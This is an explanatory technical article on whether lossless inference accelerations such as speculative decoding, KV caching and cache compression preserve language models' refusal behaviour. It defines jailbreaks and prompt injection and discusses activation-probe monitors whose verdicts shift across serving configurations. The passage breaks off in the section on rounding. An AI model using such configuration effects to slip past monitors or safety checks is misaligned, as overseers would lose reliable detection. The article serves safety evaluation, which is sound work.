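# Do lossless inference accelerations preserve the safety behaviour of language models?

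## How language model inference is sped up, and what lossless means

Inference is the running of a trained language model to produce text. It takes computing time, so engineers have devised many ways to make it faster or cheaper. Some of these methods come with a proof that they don't change the probabilities of the model's outputs. Others change the computation itself, and their designers call them lossless or nearly lossless because scores on standard tests barely change. Developers check a model's safety behaviour, such as its refusal to help with a crime, under one serving set-up, but the public may use the model under another.

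### Generating text token by token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Token i has probability exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. The serving program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

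Suppose the reply to a harmful request has only two plausible first tokens, "Sorry" with a logit of 2 and "Sure" with a logit of 1. The model opens with "Sorry" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program takes the token with the highest logit. This is called greedy decoding, and in theory it gives the same reply every time.

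A language model handles a request in two phases. It processes the whole prompt in parallel during prefill, then generates the reply one token per pass during decode. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, needs two vectors for every earlier token, a key and a value. To avoid recomputing them at each step, the program stores them in the KV cache, which grows with every token. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) calculate the memory use of Llama-3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its weights take 16 GB. Its cache takes 537 MB for a text of about 4,000 tokens and would take 17.2 GB, more than the weights, at 128,000 tokens.

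To produce one token, the chip has to read all the weights and the whole cache from memory, and it does very little arithmetic with each number it reads. An Nvidia H100 reads at most 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading 16 GB takes almost 5 milliseconds. This limits a single request to roughly 200 tokens a second, however fast the chip can multiply, and leaves the multiplying units mostly idle. *SpecPilot* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the matrix multiplications of a 27-billion-parameter model on this chip took 17.88 milliseconds for one token and 18.58 for 64. The chip can therefore process another 63 tokens in almost the same time, provided that something can guess what they are.

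### The main ways to go faster

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model, whose output is wanted, checks them all in a single pass. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* that each round yields between 1 and k + 1 tokens when the draft model proposes k. An acceptance rule compares the two models' probabilities to decide which proposals to keep, and a proof shows that the output then follows the target model's distribution. *DiFR* (2025) puts the usual speedup at two to three times. In *Lossless but Not Free*, Chordiya (2026) got a speedup of at most 1.61 times on consumer hardware, and three of the five configurations ran slower than without it. Some designers use relaxed acceptance, which keeps draft tokens that the exact rule would reject. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *A Calibrated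 Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* that the proof does not apply to relaxed acceptance.

Caching and batching save repeated work. When many requests begin with the same text, prefix caching computes the keys and values for that text once and reuses them. Batching processes several requests together, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them. According to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026), modern systems commonly use continuous batching, in which requests join and leave the batch between steps. Neither technique changes the function that the model computes. However, a user's request shares its batch with whatever requests other users send at that moment, and the size of the batch can change how the chip rounds numbers.

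KV-cache compression reduces the memory the cache uses. Llama-3.1-405B needs about 500 KB of cache per token, according to figures in *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026). One method, eviction, drops the entries of some tokens. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that choose what to drop by position, by how much attention a token has received, or by properties of the stored vectors. Another method, quantization, keeps every token but stores its vectors in fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16. With both methods, attention uses different cached data than it would in the full model.

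Quantized attention computes the matrix products inside attention with low-precision numbers, and is often used with a quantized cache. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested 8-bit attention and an 8-bit cache together, so the 0.79-point drop in average accuracy they found for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is the combined effect of both.

Approximate sampling speeds up the last step of each pass. Many services sample only from the few most probable tokens, which the program must first find in a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000. An approximate search finds them faster but occasionally misses one. Exact shortcuts also exist. Li and colleagues score all tokens with an 8-bit copy of the final layer, use an error bound to discard those that cannot score highest, and rescore the rest at full precision. This cut the step from 878 to 482 microseconds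 and never changes the greedy choice.

### Three meanings of lossless

The word "lossless" covers claims of very different strength, and a proof of one is easily mistaken for a proof of another.

The strictest claim is that the accelerated system yields the same bits. Li and colleagues make this claim for the weights, which they store in a 12-bit format. The server restores every original 16-bit weight exactly and checks the match when it loads the model. Identical weights don't guarantee identical text, because a new GPU routine may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. Li and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard for the text. Under greedy decoding, every token must be the top choice of a pass over the exact weights, with allowance for near-ties where rounding can change the top choice. A system can meet this standard and still fail a test that requires identical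 text.

A weaker claim is that the output distribution stays the same. The user may get a different reply, but every possible reply keeps its probability. Speculative decoding with the exact rule is meant to preserve the distribution. The *Speculative Decoding* guide for vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, calls it lossless "up to the precision limits of hardware numerics". At temperature zero, one reply has all the probability, so the same distribution means the same text, apart from rounding effects.

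The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If one setting opens with "Sorry" 73% of the time and another 70%, with "Sure" as the only alternative, the distance is 0.03. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, subtract this distance from one to get the highest rate at which two models could agree on a token, and call a compressed model "distribution-lossless" when the average rate reaches 0.99. This threshold is looser than it sounds, because if the rate were 0.99 at every position, the two models would agree on an entire 200-token reply only about 13% of the time.

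The weakest claim is that benchmark scores hold. Helcig and colleagues call a model "task-lossless" when its accuracy stays within the original's run-to-run variation. They achieved this with as little as 3.3 bits per weight, but needed 5 to 6 to meet their distribution threshold. Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original from public test records. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right. Li and colleagues deliberately added a bias to some of the logits, and task accuracy did not reveal it.

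If a method's outputs are bit-identical to the original model's, their distribution is identical too, and so are the expected benchmark scores. Neither implication holds in reverse, so equal scores don't show that the distribution is unchanged. The benchmarks also tend to cover mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so they may include no harmful requests.

In the table, a method is exact if it would leave the output distribution unchanged given correct code and no rounding error. An approximate method changes the computation even without rounding error.

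| Method | What its designers claim stays the same | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact weight formats | The bits of the stored weights | Exact |
| Prefix caching and batching | The output distribution; the bits too, if results do not depend on the batch | Exact |
| Speculative decoding with the exact rule | The output distribution | Exact |
| Speculative decoding with relaxed acceptance | Benchmark scores, roughly | Approximate |
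| Eviction from the KV cache | Benchmark scores, roughly | Approximate |
| KV-cache quantization | Benchmark scores, roughly | Approximate |
| Quantized attention | Benchmark scores, roughly | Approximate |
| Approximate sampling | As a rule none of the three, only a high chance of finding the top tokens | Approximate |

A method that is exact by design can still change a model's outputs in practice, because real systems round numbers and have bugs. Kübler and colleagues ran one model in four ways that should make no difference, including a plain rerun and a move to other hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of test answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but average accuracy showed no significant loss.

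### Which behaviour counts as safety behaviour

The most familiar safety behaviour is refusal, where the model declines a harmful request. Refusing harmless requests is a failure, so careful studies count those refusals too. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give, for instance by presenting the request as role-play. In a prompt injection, an attacker targets an application built on a model by planting instructions that conflict with the model's assigned task, for instance in a web page that the model will read. The attack success rate is the share of these attacks that produce the harmful or unintended output.

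Operators also rely on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every query and often contains the safety rules. Chen and colleagues test whether a model with a compressed cache still obeys an instruction to keep that prompt secret.

Some monitors are activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it runs and flag signs of, for example, deception or misuse. Developers typically train a probe under one serving configuration and use it under others, as Khatri notes in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). A stable monitor gives the same verdict on the same example under each configuration. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to this stability, and Khatri found that it understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine.

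### How experiments measure a change

The basic design is a paired test, in which researchers run the same prompts through the same model twice, change only the serving setting, and compare the results prompt by prompt. Pairing removes much of the noise because the same questions tend to be hard in both runs. In a worked example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), it cuts the variance of the difference by a third.

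A paired test depends on the prompts where the two runs disagree. A refusal flip is a prompt that the model refuses under one setting and answers under the other. If six of 1,000 harmful prompts go from refusal to answer and four go the other way, the refusal rate falls by 0.2 percentage points, but ten prompts have flipped. If the new setting favoured neither direction, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of six to four would be unremarkable. All ten would go from refusal to answer only about once in a thousand tries. McNemar's test uses this reasoning, and Kübler and colleagues recommend it for detecting degraded models. The two directions deserve separate reporting in any case. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives both the share of refusals that turn into compliance and the share of safe prompts that the model wrongly refuses, and a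 model can get worse on both measures.

A judge labels each reply as a refusal or an answer. The judge may be a keyword rule, a classifier, another language model or a person, and its mistakes can look like flips. In Kadadekar (2026), *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, a human reviewer checked 63 candidate flips from automatic scoring and kept 17. Many of the rest were refusals in different words. Kaplan calibrates a judge of general quality by sampling the unmodified model twice on each of 220 prompts and checking that the judge finds no difference between the samples. The average gap was −0.05 on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08, so this judge passed.

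A finding of no statistically significant difference does not show that an acceleration is safe, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. To support a claim of no meaningful change, researchers need an equivalence test. They fix a margin in advance, for example three percentage points, and test two hypotheses, that the true difference is above +3 and that it is below −3. If the data reject both, the settings are equivalent within that margin. This happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3. Kaplan uses this procedure, citing Lakens (2017), *Equivalence Tests*, and so does Kadadekar (2026) in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, but it remains rare elsewhere. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original,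 and none stated a numerical margin in advance.

Singh also gives a formula for the number of test items needed to support such a claim: n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m², where d is the share of items on which the two models disagree and m is the margin. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success when there is truly no difference. With a two-point margin, the test needs 1,855 items if the models disagree on 12% of them, and 155 if they disagree on 1%.

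The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that an experiment would detect with a given probability, usually 80%. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions, and a test of 198 questions, each answered once, can reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points. Safety test sets are often close to the smaller size; Zhang and colleagues use 200 jailbreak prompts. Kadadekar's speculative decoding study reports a minimum detectable effect of 7.4 to 8.3 points for each pair of models. At that sensitivity, a non-significant result would not rule out a five-point fall in refusals, so the claim has to rest on the equivalence test with its three-point margin.

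An equivalence test compares averages, so a model can pass it and still lose some refusals. Losing one refusal per thousand harmful requests is well within a three-percentage-point margin, but a service that receives a million such requests would then answer a thousand that it used to refuse.

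## What the exactness proofs show

Speculative decoding with the exact rule, KV caching, and a common way of computing attention in blocks all have mathematical proofs of exactness, each short enough to check by hand. Approximate methods have at best a bound on how much their output can differ from the original model's, and a bound that looks small can still allow a large rise in rare harmful replies.

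### The acceptance rule for a single token

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, arrived at the same acceptance rule independently. Let p(x) be the probability that the target model gives to x as the next token, and q(x) the probability that the draft model gives it. (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.)

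The draft model draws a token x from its distribution q, and the program accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p is the target model's distribution. The token always passes if p(x) is at least q(x), and otherwise it may be rejected. After a rejection, the program draws a replacement from a correction distribution, in which each token's probability is proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The replacement is therefore always a token that is less likely under the draft model than under the target model.

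The output follows p because the probabilities of the two ways a token x can appear add up to p(x). The draft model can propose x and the program accept it, which happens with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), or min(p(x), q(x)). Summing this over all tokens gives the overall chance of acceptance, so the chance of rejection is 1 − Σ min(p, q). Because p sums to 1, this equals Σ (p − min(p, q)), or Σ max(0, p − q). After a rejection, the program can also draw x from the correction distribution, with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)) divided by that same sum. Multiplying by the chance of rejection cancels the divisor, so x appears this way with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)). If p(x) is smaller than q(x), the two probabilities are p(x) and 0. Otherwise, they are q(x) and p(x) − q(x). They add up to p(x) in both cases.

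In a hypothetical example, the reply to a harmful request can open by refusing, complying or doing something else. The target model refuses 90% of the time, but the draft model has had less safety training and complies half the time.

| First token | p | q | Chance of acceptance once drafted | Output through acceptance | Output through correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
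| comply | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| other | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

The program accepts half of the drafts. "Refuse" is the only token with p above q, so every rejection produces a refusal. The final probabilities match the target model's, even though the draft model's most likely token is "comply".

The proof holds for any q. If the draft model complied with every harmful request, the program would accept its proposal 8% of the time and otherwise draw "refuse" or "other" in the ratio 90 to 2, so the output distribution would still be p. A poor draft model reduces only speed. Leviathan and colleagues show that the acceptance rate equals Σ min(p, q), which is one minus the total variation distance between the two models' distributions. In the example the distance is 0.5.

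### Several tokens, and greedy decoding

When the draft model proposes k tokens, the target model's single pass covers all k positions and the one after them. The program then tests the drafts from left to right. At the first rejection, it draws a correction and discards the remaining drafts, because the draft model wrote them as continuations of the rejected token. If all k drafts pass, the program draws one extra token directly from the target model's distribution at the next position.

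The one-token proof applies at each position, given the text already produced. The length of a round depends on which tokens pass, but *Understanding Target Probability Reuse in Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows that each token still has the right distribution conditional on the full history before it, however the program grouped that history into rounds. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the target model's probability for a whole reply, and its distribution for text of any fixed length.

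The number of tokens a round yields depends on the draft model. If each of k draft tokens is accepted with the same probability α, independently of the others, the expected number is (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α). With five draft tokens per round, this is 3.69 tokens at an acceptance rate of 80% and 1.97 at 50%. In one example from Leviathan and colleagues, a target model with 97 million parameters needed nine passes to generate a 38-token sentence.

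Services usually adjust a model's probabilities before sampling, for instance by changing the temperature or keeping only the most probable tokens. Leviathan and colleagues apply all such adjustments to p and q before the acceptance test. The proof then holds for the adjusted p, the distribution the service would have sampled from without speculative decoding.

Greedy decoding is a special case in which p gives probability 1 to the top token and 0 to the rest. If the draft is the top token, p(x)/q(x) is at least 1 and the draft passes. Any other draft has p(x) = 0, so the program rejects it, and the correction distribution contains only the top token. The output is therefore the text the target model would write alone. In the example, the reply would always open with a refusal.

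### What tree-shaped drafts need in addition

In a single chain of drafts, one rejection discards everything after it. *SpecInfer* (2023) therefore arranges the drafts as a tree, in which several candidate tokens can follow the same text, and has the target model check all branches in one pass. The program tries the candidates at each branching point, called siblings, one at a time. It accepts a sibling x with probability min(1, r(x)/q(x)), where r starts as p. After each rejection, it replaces r with the normalised positive part of r − q. If it rejects every sibling, it draws a token from the last r.

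Each step is the one-token rule with r in place of p, so the proof carries over, but only if some extra conditions hold. *TreeSpark* (Zhou, Wang and Wang, 2026) sets these out. The siblings must be drawn at random from the same draft distribution that the test uses. If the program forbids duplicates, it has to remove each drawn token from q, rescale the remainder and use the rescaled q for the next sibling. It may use the tokens already drawn to decide where the tree grows, but it must not discard or reorder a draw after seeing which token it is. The checking pass also needs an attention mask that lets each token attend only to its own ancestors in the tree, so that one branch does not influence another.

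A program breaks the requirement of random draws if it takes the draft model's most probable tokens as siblings and then applies the usual acceptance test. The error appears even in a tree with one branch. In the refuse/comply example, the draft would always be comply, and the program would accept it with probability 0.08/0.50 = 0.16 and refuse otherwise, which doubles the rate of compliance from 8% to 16%. Zhou and colleagues tested this shortcut where many tokens were plausible and measured a total variation distance of 0.46 from the target distribution. A better draft model does not help, because when q is close to p, the first candidate almost always passes, so the output is almost always the most probable token. Zhou and colleagues' own method draws siblings at random without duplicates, and its deviation was about as large as the sampling noise in direct draws from the target model.

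*Tsubame* (2026) lists several other exact combinations of drawing and checking candidates, and stresses that each way of choosing them needs a matching verifier. *UniVer* (2026) proves by induction that a whole tree is exact if the rule is exact at every branching point taken alone, because adding one more such branching point to an exact tree leaves it exact. The simplest safe rule, which *Sequoia* (2024) describes, draws a token from the target model at each branching point and continues down the tree if that token is among the drafted candidates there. This rule is exact for any tree, since every token comes from p, but *SpecInfer* shows that it rejects drafts more often. Greedy decoding avoids these difficulties because the program only has to check whether the target model's top token is in the tree.

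### Why KV caching is exact

KV caching is harmless only if recomputing the earlier keys and values would give the same vectors. In an ordinary text-generating model it would, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

Before the first layer, a position's internal state depends only on its own token. Each layer uses fixed weight matrices to compute the key and value from that state, and rotates the key by an angle that depends on the position's number. The state that enters the next layer depends on the keys and values at this position and earlier ones. So at every layer, the key and value at position 50 depend only on tokens 1 to 50, and adding token 51 does not change them.

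Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, prove that the cache holds no information beyond the model's internal states. They also removed the cache from six models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and recomputed everything at each step. Under greedy decoding, all 30 generated tokens were the same with and without the cache. Their proof of zero error requires both computations to perform operations in the same order. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that cached and uncached decoding can diverge in 16-bit arithmetic when the order differs.

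Prefix caching uses the same fact, but it works only for text at the start of a request. Some systems that look up documents to answer a question store each document's keys and values and reuse them wherever that document appears in a prompt. Those keys and values depend on the text before the document, so the stored ones are wrong in any new context. *KVFocus* (2026) therefore treats this reuse as an approximation and recomputes the tokens at greatest risk.

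### Why block-wise attention gives the same softmax

Attention gives each earlier token j a score sⱼ and returns an average of the value vectors, weighted by exp(sⱼ). The softmax function makes the weights sum to 1 by dividing each exp(sⱼ) by the sum over all tokens. Standard programs write the full table of scores to the chip's main memory and read it back, which is slow for long texts. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) processes the tokens in blocks and never stores the full table.

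The program keeps three running quantities: the largest score so far, m; the sum of exp(sⱼ − m); and the sum of the value vectors, each weighted by exp(sⱼ − m). Subtracting m keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer to represent. It doesn't change the result, because the factor exp(−m) appears in both sums and cancels when the program divides one by the other. When a new block contains a larger score, the program multiplies the old sums by exp(old m − new m) and then adds the new terms.

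Suppose the scores are 1 and 3 in the first block and 4 in the second. After the first block, m is 3 and the sum is exp(−2) + 1 = 1.135. The second block raises m to 4, so the program multiplies 1.135 by exp(−1) and adds 1, which gives 1.418. Computing the sum over all three scores at once gives exp(−3) + exp(−1) + 1, which is also 1.418. Either way, the last token has a weight of 1/1.418, or about 71%.

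Dao and colleagues prove that their full algorithm returns the same output as ordinary attention. In one training measurement on a medium-sized GPT-2 model, it cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although it did slightly more arithmetic. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) uses the same rescaling and describes it as involving no approximation. The original paper also offers a block-sparse version that is faster still, but the proof does not cover it because it skips some blocks and so leaves terms out of the sums.

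### Methods with no exactness theorem

Evicting tokens from the KV cache, like skipping blocks, is inexact because it removes terms from the sum. If the program drops the token with score 1 from the example above, the sum becomes 1.368 and the weights of the other two tokens rise by 3.6%. The effect on the reply depends on what the lost token's value vector contributed, and no general theorem bounds it. KV-cache quantization keeps all the terms but alters the keys and values, which changes the scores and the vectors that attention averages. Quantized attention introduces similar errors into the products. Approximate sampling and relaxed acceptance have no exactness theorem either.

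For reused document caches, *KVFocus* states that greedy decoding chooses the same token as long as the error in the logits is less than half the gap between the two highest. At worst, the error lowers the top logit and raises the runner-up by the same amount, so the two meet when the error reaches half the gap. If "Sorry" has a logit of 2 and "Sure" a logit of 1, any error below 0.5 leaves the choice unchanged. But if "Sure" has a logit of 1.98, an error of 0.01 may be enough to change it. The condition applies to one token at a time and does not ensure that a given method's errors will stay below the limit on prompts where the logits for refusing and complying are close.

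### What exactness implies for safety

An exact method does not change the expected value of any score that depends only on the text of a reply, such as one that assigns 1 to a harmful answer and 0 to anything else. The expected value is the sum, over all possible replies, of each reply's probability times its score, and an exact method leaves all those probabilities unchanged.

The guarantee covers refusal rates, wrongful refusals of harmless requests, the frequency of leaked system prompts, and properties that no one has thought to measure. It holds even when the judge is unreliable, because the judge is scoring the same distribution of replies. An attacker cannot gain by adapting either. Given the conversation so far, each reply has the same distribution as it would without acceleration, so the whole conversation does too. The result holds separately for every prompt, including jailbreaks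 written after the safety tests. Exactness also preserves the target model's faults, so the accelerated system in the refuse/comply example still complies 8% of the time.

The target model's activations are fixed for a given text, so an activation probe that reads them at the emitted tokens gives the same distribution of verdicts as it would without acceleration. But during speculative decoding the target model also processes draft tokens that are later rejected, and a probe that read those positions too would score text that no user sees. The proof also does not cover timing. Tokens arrive faster where the draft model agrees with the target model, so the pace of a reply can change even though the distribution of its text does not.

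Two decoding methods can have the same output distribution and still produce different text, even with the same seed, the number that initialises the random number generator. With a fixed seed, ordinary decoding can repeat its reply. Speculative decoding uses the random numbers differently because it also draws them for the draft, the acceptance test and sometimes the correction, so Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues don't expect the two methods to give identical outputs. An engineer who finds a harmful reply in the logs and reruns the prompt with the same seed, but without speculation, may well get a refusal.

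Refusal flips are unavoidable for the same reason. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, two independent runs will disagree in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A paired test at temperature 1 would therefore show flips even for an exact method, with about as many in each direction. Only a clear imbalance between the directions would be evidence against exactness. At temperature zero, even one flip means there is a rounding effect or a fault.

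Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues tested their method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With sampling, the model scored 0.112 on a summarisation test without speculation and 0.114 with it. On a programming test, it scored 45.1% without speculation and 47.0% with it. These results are consistent with the theorem, but benchmark scores are weak evidence about the distribution. The claim about safety rests on the proof and on how well a real system meets the proof's conditions.

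### How far an inexact rule can drift

For relaxed acceptance, Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for the output under any acceptance rule. Let a(x) be the probability of accepting a drafted token x, and R(x) the distribution from which the program draws after a rejection. Then token x appears with probability

q(x) a(x) + (1 − A) R(x),

where A is the overall acceptance rate, the sum of q(u) a(u) over all tokens u. The first term is the acceptance route and the second the rejection route. With the exact choices of a and R, the formula gives p(x).

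One relaxed rule in their comparison adds a constant to the acceptance ratio and keeps the exact correction distribution. With a constant of 0.2 in the refuse/comply example, the program accepts comply with probability 0.36 instead of 0.16, and other with probability 0.40 instead of 0.20. The overall acceptance rate rises modestly, from 50% to 62%, but the output becomes 78% refuse, 18% comply and 4% other, which more than doubles the rate of compliance.

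The total variation distance between this output and p is 0.12. Zhang and colleagues prove that this distance is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the average change in acceptance probability over the draft model's proposals, which here is 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.12. The second is the rejection rate times the distance between the program's correction distribution and the exact one, which is zero here. The second term matters if a programmer keeps the exact acceptance test but draws corrections from p itself, which may seem natural. Half the drafts are still rejected, but 8% of the corrections now comply. The output then complies 12% of the time instead of 8%, and its distance from p is 0.05.

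At temperature zero, accepting a token with a slightly lower logit can produce the largest possible distance. Another rule in the comparison, MARS, accepts the target model's second choice when the ratio of its logit to the first choice's logit is above a threshold. If "Sorry" has a logit of 2, "Sure" has a logit of 1.9, and the threshold is 0.9, MARS accepts "Sure" whenever the draft model proposes it. The target model alone would always have written "Sorry", so the distance for that token is 1.

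To get from single tokens to the score of a whole reply, Zhang and colleagues imagine a series of systems. The first uses the target model's distribution throughout. The next uses the relaxed rule for the first token only, the one after that for the first two, and so on until the last system uses it everywhere. Neighbouring systems differ at just one position, t. Changing the distribution there moves an amount of probability equal to the distance TVₜ from some tokens to others. The expected final score can change by at most that amount times Iₜ, the gap between the best and the worst expected score that any choice of token at position t could lead to. Adding up the steps gives the metric-drift bound:

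|expected score under the relaxed rule − expected score under the target model| ≤ Σₜ TVₜ × Iₜ,

with the largest values of TVₜ and Iₜ over all preceding texts. For scores between 0 and 1 the change also cannot exceed 1.

Suppose a reply that opens with "comply" is always harmful and any other reply never is. Then I₁ is 1, and a distance of 0.12 at the first token can raise the harm rate by at most 12 percentage points. The actual rise is 10 points, from 8% to 18%. At later positions the outcome is already settled and Iₜ is zero, so even large deviations would not change the harm rate. This is an extreme case, but Zhang and colleagues also estimate that most of the sensitivity on security tests is in the first few tokens. In a mathematics problem, an error at any step can make the answer wrong, so the sensitivity is spread more evenly.

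The argument does not depend on the source of the deviation, so it also applies to a compressed cache or low-precision attention, provided that someone can bound the distance at each token. That is hard to do for every possible text, and Iₜ is no easier to bound. Zhang and colleagues estimate Iₜ by trying the target model's most probable tokens and sampling several continuations of each, which can miss an unlikely token with serious consequences. The resulting bound is therefore a good explanation of why safety can suffer while benchmark scores hold, but it does not certify that a particular system is safe.

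### Why a small distance does not rule out rare harms

A small total variation distance between two systems' distributions over whole replies means that common events happen at nearly the same rate in both. With a distance of 0.001, a refusal rate of 90% in one system can be no lower than 89.9% in the other.

Now suppose that the original model gives a seriously harmful reply once in 100,000 requests, a probability of 0.00001. The same distance allows that probability to reach 0.00101, about a hundred times as high. Over a million such requests, ten harmful replies could become 1,010. But the distance does not determine which replies become more likely, and if the 0.001 moved only among harmless replies, the harm rate would stay the same. Experiments are needed to find out whether an approximate method shifts probability towards harm.

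This question would be hard to answer with ordinary experiments. Even at the raised rate, a test with 200 requests would have an 82% chance of producing no harmful replies. It would take almost 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

The problem gets worse as replies get longer, because distances at single tokens can add up. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.001 over 200 tokens, the average distance per token would have to be at most 0.000005. Helcig and colleagues use a threshold of 0.01 per token to call a compressed model "distribution-lossless", which is 2,000 times as large.

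A limit on the ratio between two probabilities controls rare events better than a limit on their difference. Leviathan and colleagues' relaxed version of speculative decoding has such a ratio limit. It multiplies q(x) by a lenience factor l between 0 and 1 before comparing it with p(x), so no token can appear with more than 1/l times its probability under the target model. In the refuse/comply example, l = 0.5 raises comply from 8% to 16%, the most this limit allows. At the same setting, a probability of one in 100,000 could rise only to two in 100,000. In Leviathan and colleagues' translation test, the speedup rose from 2.5 times with the exact rule to 3.1 times at l = 0.5 and 5 times at l = 0.1.

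Over a reply, though, the ratios multiply. With l = 0.5, the probability of a ten-token sequence can rise by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the guarantee is useful only if harm depends on very few tokens. Leviathan and colleagues also point out that the rule sets no minimum probability for a token, so it may make replies less diverse.

A limit on logit errors similarly limits changes in token probabilities. At temperature 1, if no logit moves by more than δ, no token's probability changes by a factor of more than exp(2δ). If δ is 0.01, each probability changes by at most about 2% of its value, however rare the token is. Over 200 tokens, however, the probability of the whole sequence could change by a factor of up to exp(4), or about 55.

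### What the proofs assume

An exact method remains exact only if its implementation satisfies the proof's conditions. One condition is that the q in the acceptance test is the distribution from which the program drew the draft. The shortcut with tree-shaped drafts violates this condition, as would a program that drew drafts at one temperature and tested them with probabilities from another. In *TreeSpark*, the program recomputes the draft distributions when it checks the tree, and Zhou and colleagues ensure that the results match the originals bit for bit.

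The random draws also have to be independent. Suppose a faulty program uses the same random number between 0 and 1 to choose the draft and to test it. If it drafts comply whenever the number is below 0.50 and accepts comply whenever the number is below 0.16, comply comes out 16% of the time instead of 8%. Each use of the number would look correct on its own. Real systems use pseudo-random generators, which work as long as their output behaves like independent draws.

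The rest of the code also has to be correct. The developers of vLLM test whether samples from its acceptance routine converge on the target distribution, and whether greedy decoding gives the same text with and without speculation. Such tests are valuable, but they cover only the settings the developers try, and serving programs have had faults that changed their outputs.

The proof also assumes that the checking pass yields the same p as ordinary decoding. In principle it does, because a position's result doesn't depend on later tokens, so the target model can score several positions at once. Caching is exact for the same reason. The program must use the right attention mask and remove the keys and values of rejected drafts from the cache. If the checking pass produces a slightly different distribution, the proof still holds, but the output follows that distribution instead of the one the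 developers tested.

Finally, all these proofs use real numbers with unlimited precision, whereas computers round. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues claim exactness only "within hardware numerics" and warn that a single token changed by rounding can lead to two very different greedy replies. The vLLM developers do not promise the same token probabilities from one run to the next.

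## How rounding error changes generated text

Rounding error, which the proofs of losslessness leave out, can change most of a reply generated with greedy decoding. This can also happen without acceleration when a server's load changes.

### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with an exponent that sets the scale and a mantissa that holds the digits. A format with fewer mantissa bits has wider gaps between the numbers it can represent.

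| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap just above 1 | Gap between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.016 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.125 |

Many models run in bf16, and their largest logits can lie between 16 and 32, where bf16 can only move in steps of 0.125.

After each addition, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number that the format can hold. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate the effect with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bf16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0027 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and so does the result of adding 0.0016:

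(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078, but 0.0016 + (0.0027 + 1) = 1.

In fp32, either order gives about 1.0043. More bits make the discrepancies smaller but don't remove them. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab used 64-bit arithmetic to add eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results.

### From server load to a different reply

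A GPU runs a language model as a series of kernels, programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Each number in the product of two matrices is a sum of thousands of terms. With a large batch, there are enough sums to keep all of the GPU's cores busy, so each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, this would leave many cores idle, so the kernel may instead split each sum across several cores and combine the partial results. This groups the same terms differently, which changes the rounding.

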